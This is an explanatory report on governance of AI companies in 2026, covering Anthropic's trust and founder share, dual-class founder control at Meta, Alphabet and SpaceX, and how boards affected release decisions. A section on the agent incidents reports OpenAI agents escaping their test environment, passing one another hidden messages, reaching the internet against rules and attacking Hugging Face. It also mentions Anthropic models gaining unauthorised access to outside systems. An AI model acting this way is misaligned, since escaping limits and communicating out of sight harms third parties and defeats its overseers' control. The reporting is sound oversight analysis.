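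This majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). With his seat empty, the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei's side would have won an even split on most questions.

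The trust may not be able to fill its fourth seat alone. Zinner notes that the charter requires additional approval for one of the trust's four directors. Without that approval, the trust would be back to three directors, the same number that the founders elect.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats, and Daniela chairs the board. Before the offering, investors with preferred stock elected the third director, Yasmin Razavi. The founder share now controls that seat too, so outside investors can no longer choose a director.

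### Who can end the trust

Trustees who choose their own successors could make serious mistakes for years without anyone being able to replace them. One safeguard is a kill switch, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders end the trustees' powers. Anthropic's trust had one from the start. As the Harvard forum's 2023 article describes, there were three ways to amend the arrangement:

- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change
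- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board
- a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent

The third was the kill switch, which required a larger majority over time, on the theory that the company's commitment should become firmer as its technology became more powerful. By November 2025 the required majority was 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page whose facts an AI model checks against source documents. At that level, shareholders with a little over 15% of the votes could block the kill switch.

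Outsiders found this hard to assess at the time because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from the few public descriptions that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees fairly easily. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented and large majorities of several classes of stock approved. The loops analysis found no clause in the charter that let shareholders act without the trust, and inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic publicly filed that agreement and its agreement with the founders on October 26.

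Mowshowitz, who read the filing in detail, concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. The two new classes of stock make this possible. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so nobody can win a majority without them. Class E gives employees a vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", and Mowshowitz's conclusion implies that these include the trust's powers.

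On this reading, the trust is safer from outside investors than it used to be. Under the old rule, Anthropic's investors could in principle have ended the trust if nearly all of them wanted to, but now they would also need the founders' support. Even if Anthropic had kept the 85% threshold and applied it to the new general vote, the Class A shares could supply only 49.9% of the votes.

But the trust exists to supervise the company's leaders, who now hold half of the power to overrule it. People who work for them hold the other half. The arrangement protects the trust much better from the stock market than from Anthropic.

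How much this matters depends on how many employees would have to agree. If every employee had the same number of votes, the founders would need to persuade just over half of the staff under a simple majority rule, but about one employee in six could stop them if the threshold were 85%.

### The case for protecting the founders

Anthropic argues that responsible decisions about AI will sometimes cost money, and that shareholders may punish leaders who make them. In its filing, the company calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that lower the share price. It has given up revenue before by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

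These examples are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some losses for other goals. They are weaker evidence that the founders needed more votes, because the company made both decisions before the founders had any. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was a private company then and could choose its investors, whereas anyone can buy stock in a listed company, including people who want quick profits.

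Still, the trust already protected Anthropic from such people. It elects most of the board, so shareholders could not have taken over the company by voting, even without a founder share. The founder share adds control of three more seats, shareholder resolutions, and votes on matters such as a merger. It also gives the founders a defence against the trust. The founders know far more about AI than the trustees, and this defence could be useful if the trustees turned out to be careless or badly informed, but it helps the founders just as much if the trustees are right.

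Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that may reassure investors. Technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most votes, so their control may not have caused the higher returns. Shareholder returns are also a poor measure of whether a company kept to its mission.

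Partners and customers can also put pressure on a company without having votes, and no class of stock can stop them from refusing to lend or leaving. At OpenAI in 2023, investors with no votes helped bring Sam Altman back because the company needed their money. Anthropic needs a lot of money too. By Zinner's count, it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The offering and the private sale raised about $117 billion after costs, which covers the first year but not the rest. Google, which sells computing power to Anthropic, has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions.

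### If the trust tried to remove Amodei

Critics worry about what would happen if the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei after concluding that he had misled them about a dangerous model. OpenAI's employees could answer a similar decision only by threatening to leave, which an offer from Microsoft made believable. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could stay and vote with the founders to overrule the trust, without needing an outside offer.

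Anthropic's employees would have some of the same reasons as OpenAI's to side with their chief executive. They work under him every day and have probably never met a trustee. Many own stock that could fall sharply if he left. The directors might also have evidence that they could not share with thousands of employees, as OpenAI's directors believed they did.

Employees might still use their votes to defend the trust. Some of them joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and a vote would let them oppose the founders without resigning. A secret ballot would make this easier than it was at OpenAI, where dissenting staff would have had to refuse to sign a public letter. But Rijo found that Class E stock disappears when its holder joins a competitor, so an employee who left for one in protest would lose this influence.

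## Founder voting control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX control shareholder votes through super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each. This method is older and more common than the one used at Anthropic, where the founders control the general shareholder vote through one special share.

| Company | Founders in control | Share of the votes | Share of the company | Can the board dismiss the chief executive? |
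|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | Yes, but Zuckerberg can then replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | Less than 11% | Yes, and neither founder is chief executive |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4% | About 46%, including shares he has yet to earn | No |

### How a minority stake becomes a majority

Meta has the simplest structure of the three. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), the company had 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares in April 2026. Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the ten-vote shares and very few of the others. This gave him 13.5% of all shares (about 342 million of 2,538 million) but 60.8% of the votes (3,419 million of 5,620 million).

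If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company in ten-vote shares and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority of the votes whenever *10x > 1 − x*, or when *x* is more than one-eleventh (about 9.1%). Meta's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when their holder sells them to the public, so Mark Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his stake, before he lost his majority.

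Alphabet also has shares with no vote, which make up 45% of its stock. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, notes that Alphabet pays its staff in these shares. This reduces the founders' ownership every year but not their voting power. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal in a database run by a network of investors, estimates that they own less than 11% of the company.

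Musk owns much more of SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The voting figure in the table comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus it filed shortly before selling shares to the public in June. The share counts in the prospectus imply that he has about 46% of the stock. That includes 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that he can already vote but will fully own only if he meets performance and other conditions. These shares carry 13 billion votes, compared with about 7.4 billion for all of SpaceX's one-vote shares.

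### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Meta's board considers eleven of its twelve directors independent, and all eleven joined after Zuckerberg, who has led the company since 2004. If they dismissed him, he could vote them out and have a new board reappoint him.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, together hold a majority of the votes but no longer run the company. They are directors, each with a salary of $1 a year, and Sundar Pichai is the chief executive. At least seven of the other nine directors joined the board before Pichai became chief executive in December 2019. He is probably easier to remove than most chief executives, as long as the founders agree. Neither founder has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could decide the matter if the two disagreed.

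SpaceX's charter goes further than Meta's. The ten-vote shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Only a majority of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as a director, as chair or as chief executive, so even a unanimous board could not dismiss him. Pension fund overseers objected to this in a letter before the listing, concluding that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

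Musk would also find it hard to lose this protection by selling stock. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg needs to hold about one-eleventh of the company to win a shareholder vote. At SpaceX, Musk needs only a majority of the remaining ten-vote shares. Other people hold fewer than 500 million of these, so his 1.3 billion unearned shares would give him that majority even if he sold all his other shares.

### How outside shareholders have voted

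In 2026, shareholders at Meta and Alphabet proposed giving every share one vote. They asked the boards to phase in the change within seven years, or another period the boards could justify. Both proposals failed because neither could pass without the founders' support.

At Meta, the proposal received 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The company does not publish results by share class, but Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes must have made up most of the opposition. Corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that the proposal won 26.5% of the votes for and against, but 85.2% without Zuckerberg's. The same method shows that most outside votes went against one director, John Elkann, who kept his seat.

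Alphabet's proposal won 31.1% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was 95.9% outside the ten-vote shares, assuming every ten-vote share opposed it. This is close to the highest figure the totals allow, because people other than Page and Brin hold some of those shares and may have voted for the proposal. Excluding only the two founders' votes, support was about 79%.

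These votes are good evidence that outside investors would like more power, but weaker evidence that they would use it to replace the founders. An investor gives up almost nothing by supporting a proposal that cannot pass. By corpgov's figures, 79.4% of the outside votes at the same meeting supported keeping Zuckerberg on Meta's board.

The results also do not suggest that equal voting would make either company much more careful with AI. When Alphabet's shareholders voted on whether to write AI oversight into the duties of the board's audit committee, only an estimated 11.5% of votes outside the ten-vote shares were in favour. A request for a report on the data used to train AI got more support, with 37.6% at Alphabet and 32.9% at Meta, but would have failed at both companies even without the founders' votes. Investors may have thought the proposals badly designed or unnecessary, but the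 outside majority for equal voting rights did not extend to stricter AI governance.

SpaceX's shareholders may struggle to hold such a vote at all. The company's bylaws, which use a Texas law, require anyone making a proposal to have held 3% of the voting shares, or $1 million worth, for six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of that power, so the proposer would have to ask Musk for his support.

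### Google DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Unlike a founder with super-voting shares, the leaders of Google DeepMind have no votes to resist their parent company's decisions, because Alphabet owns the whole business.

DeepMind's founders sold their London company to Google in 2014 and reportedly obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had since spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, became head of the combined unit.

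The leaders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards, they could threaten to leave, but Google had no obligation to give them a separate board. A promise about how a subsidiary will govern itself is fairly weak unless someone outside the parent company can enforce it.

It is unclear whether independence would have made DeepMind safer. It could have let the laboratory delay a model that Google wanted to sell, but it could also have protected Hassabis and his colleagues from removal if they made serious mistakes. Alphabet can now replace them, but it has no special legal duty to put safety first. Its board answers to shareholders, and Page and Brin hold most of the votes.

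### How xAI gave up its public commitment

xAI once had a legal commitment to benefit the public. Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation the next month, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. Nevada requires companies with this status to report each year on the benefit they provide.

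The company ended its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024 by amending its charter, and few people noticed. When it sued OpenAI that November, it still described itself to the court as a benefit corporation, and it was still doing so in May 2025, before the change became public.

OpenAI took much longer to change its structure because a nonprofit controlled the business and the company had to satisfy two attorneys general. xAI had no nonprofit above it, so the people who controlled the company could drop its commitment whenever they wanted, without telling the public.

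xAI's later mergers also depended heavily on Musk. It acquired X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI the following February. SpaceX describes both as transactions between "entities under common control". In such a deal, the same person has power over the buyer and the seller, so other investors cannot assume that the two sides bargained hard over the price. SpaceX's investors had backed a rocket and satellite company, and they now also own a stake in an AI developer and a social network.

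### What the evidence shows about dual-class companies

More companies are listing with unequal voting rights. According to Jay Ritter's figures, reported by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings that year, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

The high returns that Ritter found for technology companies with several classes of stock are weaker evidence for founder control than they seem. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share with equal votes but only $90 with a founder in permanent control. Investors who expect this pay $90 and can still earn a normal return from then on, even though founder control has reduced the company's value by a tenth. The high returns may have come from companies doing better than investors expected, and they don't show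 what those companies would have been worth with equal votes.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a list of dual-class companies in the United States and studied their value. Insiders' share of the votes at these companies often differs from their share of the profits, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

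Founders of weaker companies might demand more votes, so the three economists also used facts that predict a dual-class structure but should not affect value directly, such as whether a company bears a person's name. These estimates were similar in size but statistically less certain. The study is decent but inconclusive evidence that votes without a matching financial stake reduce value.

Meta's spending on Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, shows why a gap between votes and ownership could matter. The division accounted for 18% of Meta's $117.7 billion in costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. If all of that were wasted, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.9 billion of the loss through his stake, and other shareholders, who could not stop the spending by voting, would bear about $18 billion. But if the division succeeds, they will also receive most of the gains from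 a project they might have cancelled.

Any advantage of founder control seems to fade as a company ages. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to be worth more than similar single-class companies when they list, but the premium disappears in the years after. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to those whose super-voting shares had an end date.

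This could be because founders' talents matter most while a company is young. Founders may also sell stock over time and keep their votes, which widens the gap between their votes and their ownership that Gompers and colleagues found harmful. But founders who accept an end date may run better companies for other reasons, so Jackson's comparison does not prove that the end date caused the difference.

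Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average benefit of founder control seems to disappear. But they are among the most successful companies in history, and averages from much smaller businesses may not apply to them. SpaceX listed in 2026, so it is still at the stage where the evidence most favours founders.

### The case for and against founder control

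Meta defends its structure by saying it lets directors and managers "focus on the long term." This argument has some force in AI, because companies must pay for data centres years before they know what the models will earn. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion. A chief executive who feared losing a shareholder vote might have spent less, even if the investment was a good one. Voting control could also let a founder hold back a dangerous model while competitors released theirs.

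Founders also have a lot of their own money at stake. At a market value of $1.5 trillion, Zuckerberg's 13.5% of Meta is worth about $200 billion. He bears only a small fraction of any loss, but in dollars he probably loses more than any other individual shareholder. That gives him a strong reason to avoid obvious waste.

Zuckerberg's stake in Meta gives him less reason to prevent harm to people outside the company than harm to its shareholders. If a model helped criminals commit fraud but the share price barely moved, his stake would lose little value. Outside investors have the same weak incentive, but if all shares had equal votes, they could at least replace a leader whose conduct became a serious legal or political risk. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a body like Anthropic's trust that could replace the leader instead.

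The main argument against founder control is that it removes the usual remedy for a leader's failure, which is dismissal. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a board can regain some independence after bad results, but a founder with a majority of the votes can prevent this indefinitely. Investors can sell their shares, and a falling price may persuade the founder to change course, but neither can make the founder leave.

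Founder voting control matters even to people who think highly of the present founders. A good record at 40 is limited evidence of someone's judgement at 70, and AI may require different skills from social networks or rockets. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk pass ten-vote shares to family members and certain trusts without converting them to one-vote shares, so people whom investors never had a chance to assess could end up controlling the company.

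### Giving founder control an end date

A sunset provision, which turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event, would keep some of the benefits of founder control while limiting how long it lasts. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* notes that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends a phase-out over seven years. If Google and Facebook had adopted a seven-year limit when they listed, their founders' extra votes would have ended in 2011 and 2019 respectively. The super-voting shares at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no fixed end date.

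The extra votes could instead end when the founder dies, leaves the company or owns less than a certain share of it. Ending them at death or departure would prevent heirs from inheriting control, but it would give a failing founder another reason to stay. A minimum stake of, say, 10% would keep the founder's financial interest from becoming too small, but it would not help if the founder kept the stock and became a poor leader.

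A fixed date deals with that case better, but it could fall at a bad time. A founder in the last year of control might rush a risky project to impress the shareholders about to gain power, or spend heavily on something only the founder knew how to run. Letting outside shareholders vote to extend the arrangement for a few years at a time could reduce this problem. A founder with a good record could well win such a vote. Most outside votes at Meta in 2026 supported both Zuckerberg's seat on the board and an end to his extra votes.

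Founders who have voting control have little reason to accept an end date for it. At SpaceX, any change to the rights of the ten-vote shares needs the approval of their holders, which in practice means Musk. Investors have the most leverage just before a company lists, when they can refuse to buy. But a fund that refuses may miss a popular offering while others buy the shares, and SpaceX listed without a sunset provision.

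## Whether boards have changed what AI companies do

Who appoints an AI company's directors matters to the public mainly if different directors would make different decisions. The decisions that most affect outsiders are usually whether to release a model, delay it or stop training it. Boards rarely make these decisions themselves, so any influence they have is hard to see.

### Who decides whether to release a model

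OpenAI has unusually detailed public rules on who decides on safeguards and releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for new models, which the company's leaders approve or reject. Stokel-Walker reported that Sam Altman or a delegate then makes the final decision on a release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still stop it.

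OpenAI's framework sets two danger levels. If a model reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The committee's formal power has grown since OpenAI wrote these rules. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until it had resolved its safety concerns. Since October 2025, it has also been able to halt a release that meets the company's own thresholds. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the framework, which OpenAI last revised in April 2025, still did not reflect this. By then, OpenAI had begun a revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

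In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework still sets the rules on who approves a release. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new one and presents important changes to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but Not For Private Gain found that it omits some of the older one's promises, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's directors might therefore have to be the ones to object if its managers wanted to break that promise.

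Other companies' rules are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, although Frazier had seen no rule giving its board the final say on a release.

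These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But where a framework names no decision-maker, the decision probably falls to the chief executive, because boards leave daily business to managers. At Meta and SpaceX, even a written board veto would be a weak check, because the founders hold voting control.

### Grading the evidence

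Companies rarely publish the minutes of their board meetings, so outsiders have to infer the directors' part in what a company did from testimony, timing and comparisons with other companies.

The table shows how strong the evidence is that the board's membership affected each of seven decisions. The evidence is "strong" if directors demonstrably changed what the company did and a board with different members would probably have acted differently. It is "weak" if directors may have had some influence but the company might well have done the same without them. It is "none" if no known facts connect the outcome to who was on the board.

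| Decision | Evidence that the board's makeup mattered | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's removal of Altman, November 2023 | Strong | WilmerHale's full findings |
| OpenAI's commercial choices after his return | Weak | Board papers on the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control |
| Delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested before May 2026 | Weak | The models, the reasons and the length of each delay |
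| OpenAI's pauses and delays after its agents' cyberattack in July 2026 | None | What the committee knew, when it knew it, and any instructions it gave |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview | Weak | What managers planned before they heard from the trustees |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, February 2026 | Weak | The directors' votes and any advice from the trustees |
| OpenAI's recruitment of two bank chief executives as directors, July 2026 | None | Who proposed them and who else the board considered |

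### OpenAI before and after the old board

The firing of Altman clearly depended on who was on the board, since it would have failed with one vote fewer. The new board had the same conduct to judge and backed him. Some of its members got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, which strengthens the case that the choice of directors mattered. But the firing had little lasting effect on who ran the company.

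It is harder to show that the new board made OpenAI more commercial. The company was already quite commercial under the old board, which had not stopped Microsoft's investment or the planned sale of staff shares.

OpenAI later loosened its rule on releasing risky models, apparently because of competition, but the replacement of its old directors cannot explain the change. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Both rules date from after the old directors left, because OpenAI published the first version of its framework a month later, in December 2023.

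A board on which Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley still had influence would probably have rejected OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business, or asked for much stronger protections. They had risked the whole company to use that control a year earlier, and it is hard to imagine them voting to give it up.

Still, they would have needed the same outside investment, and investors could have refused to provide it on the old terms. OpenAI also dropped the plan. A more resistant board might have kept more of the nonprofit's powers than the final terms did, but two attorneys general did much to shape those terms.

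### The safety committee's delays

The best evidence of the committee's work is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described "many other times" when the committee's questions or requests for data had held up a model before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee slowed some releases. Kolter had an interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, accepted that the committee had exercised its power.

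The lack of pushback from OpenAI's managers when the committee asked for delays is only weak evidence that a different committee would have acted differently. The managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they were already willing to accept. The length of the delays also matters. A two-day wait for a missing test result would hardly affect the public, while a three-month wait could give hospitals and banks time to fix their software.

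The delays could concern almost any safety issue. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee, which then had four members, dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health and models that could help someone build a weapon.

### The agent incidents of 2026

A much larger test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the agents on computer security problems, some of which may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers there. They also left one another messages in a software storage system, although OpenAI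 had meant most of them to work alone.

The warning signs began two months earlier, when an agent left the first message on May 12. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents' activity crashed the storage system on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and within days the agents found new ways to communicate and get online. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

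No public record shows whether the committee knew about any of the earlier signs, and it may well not have. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, so part-time directors are unlikely to have known about it either. The old board had the same problem in 2023.

The power to halt a release would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it. The committee could have helped only by requiring safer testing beforehand. It probably had the authority to do so, because OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general covers the development of models as well as their release. But the committee would have needed to know that OpenAI's automated monitoring did not cover these tests.

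Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the staff for this kind of oversight. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help supervise the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

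OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The company then published two long accounts of its response in August, but neither mentions the committee. Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents in September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The committee may have done a lot in private, but public information does not show it.

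### The release of Astra and the delay of its successor

OpenAI did slow down after the attack. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

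The hold ended on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first model the company had put in that category. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it, at first to selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The process took 27 days from the first public warning to the first release.

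The committee had the power to stop the release, so it must at least have allowed it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify what safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical, so it was working out the safeguards while it prepared the release. A committee with stricter members could reasonably have insisted on finishing the rules first, but there is no record of whether anyone on this one suggested it.

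Later in September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models and then held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, so he might seem to have influenced these decisions. On joining, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

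But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the concerns came from the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Altman was also publicly calling for a slowdown by then. OpenAI's August pauses happened before Christiano arrived, so the company could evidently slow down without him.

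### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the company to limit access to Mythos Preview, its model with strong cybersecurity abilities. If they changed the managers' minds, that would be an impressive result, because they have no authority over releases and could only persuade.

Even if the board encouraged a limited release, Anthropic's managers may have already decided on one for their own reasons. The model could find security flaws, and an attack by criminals using it could have badly damaged the company's reputation. Giving defenders early access also let them fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

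OpenAI also limited its first release of Astra to selected customers, though it has no trust and an entirely different board. The circumstances were not identical, and OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's approach, but the similarity suggests that a model's abilities can lead quite different companies to the same kind of release. The trustees' encouragement might still have affected details, such as how many customers got access and for how long.

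### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, even if competitors carried on. Trust appointees did not hold all four of the trust's board seats, and so a majority, until April 14. A trust-appointed majority therefore cannot have approved the change, and it might have refused.

Later events make this less likely. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 does not restore the old commitment. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also notes that the company plans to use AI to improve its own AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. US law requires a majority of directors to sign such a filing, so at least one of the trust's directors must have signed it.

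The trust has had little chance to do more, because its four directors served together for only a few weeks. Restoring a commitment the company has just dropped is also harder than defending an existing one, because managers have already made plans without it. Directors who would have opposed the change in February could have decided by October that it was too late to reverse it.

Competition is probably a better explanation than the makeup of the board. If Anthropic paused for six months while its rivals kept going, it could lose customers and researchers, and the most advanced models would come from companies it considers less careful. Even a director who cares only about safety could accept that argument. But it would apply to almost any precaution that put the company at a competitive disadvantage, so a board that always accepted it would never make the company do anything its competitors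 did not.

### Bankers on OpenAI's board

In July 2026, a month after OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible share listing, it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its boards. The existing directors made these appointments, but a different board would probably have looked for similar people. A company that plans to sell shares to the public needs directors who can check its accounts and financial risks, and bankers are an obvious choice.

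Anthropic's trustees made a similar choice in the same month, appointing the economist Ben Bernanke four months before Anthropic listed. The trust has no financial stake in the company, but it too chose an expert on finance. This is only one appointment, and Bernanke's knowledge of how shocks spread through an economy is relevant to Anthropic's mission as well as to its listing. The appointments may matter more for later decisions, if the bankers give more weight to revenue than a safety researcher in the same seat would have.

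### Pressures that any board would face

The slowdown of 2026 is useful for comparing boards because OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar pressures at the same time. They responded differently at first. In mid-August, OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September 1, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training (Kahn, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

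OpenAI probably acted first because it had just had the more serious accident. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but on a smaller scale. The difference between the companies lasted only a couple of weeks, and it should have lasted longer if their boards had caused it.

The pauses were expensive, so neither company's need for money obviously explains them. OpenAI reported "great cost" and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. But $15 million is less than 0.002% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and investors who were about to be offered shares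 might gladly have paid that to avoid a second attack. The delays probably cost far more, but the amount is not public.

The US government does not seem to have ordered the August slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily", and that the government's review of Astra before its release was also voluntary. Political pressure grew afterwards. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9, expressing "serious alarm" about the agents and about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent audits. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

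Competition can also weaken several companies' safety rules at once. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge their own risks partly by what competitors do. If each company is slightly less careful than the last one to release a model, standards can fall a long way without any board approving a large change.

These pressures could explain most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but that does not mean boards are powerless. When managers, researchers, politicians and directors all want a company to slow down, nobody can tell whether the directors could have slowed it down alone. A clearer test would be whether directors could impose a costly precaution that managers opposed and competitors did not take.

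In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quoted Christiano on AI companies' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He was giving his own opinion and is only one member of the committee. But if OpenAI stopped that work while its rivals continued, competition could not explain the decision, and its directors' influence would become a much more plausible explanation.

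## How company leaders lobby over the rules that bind them

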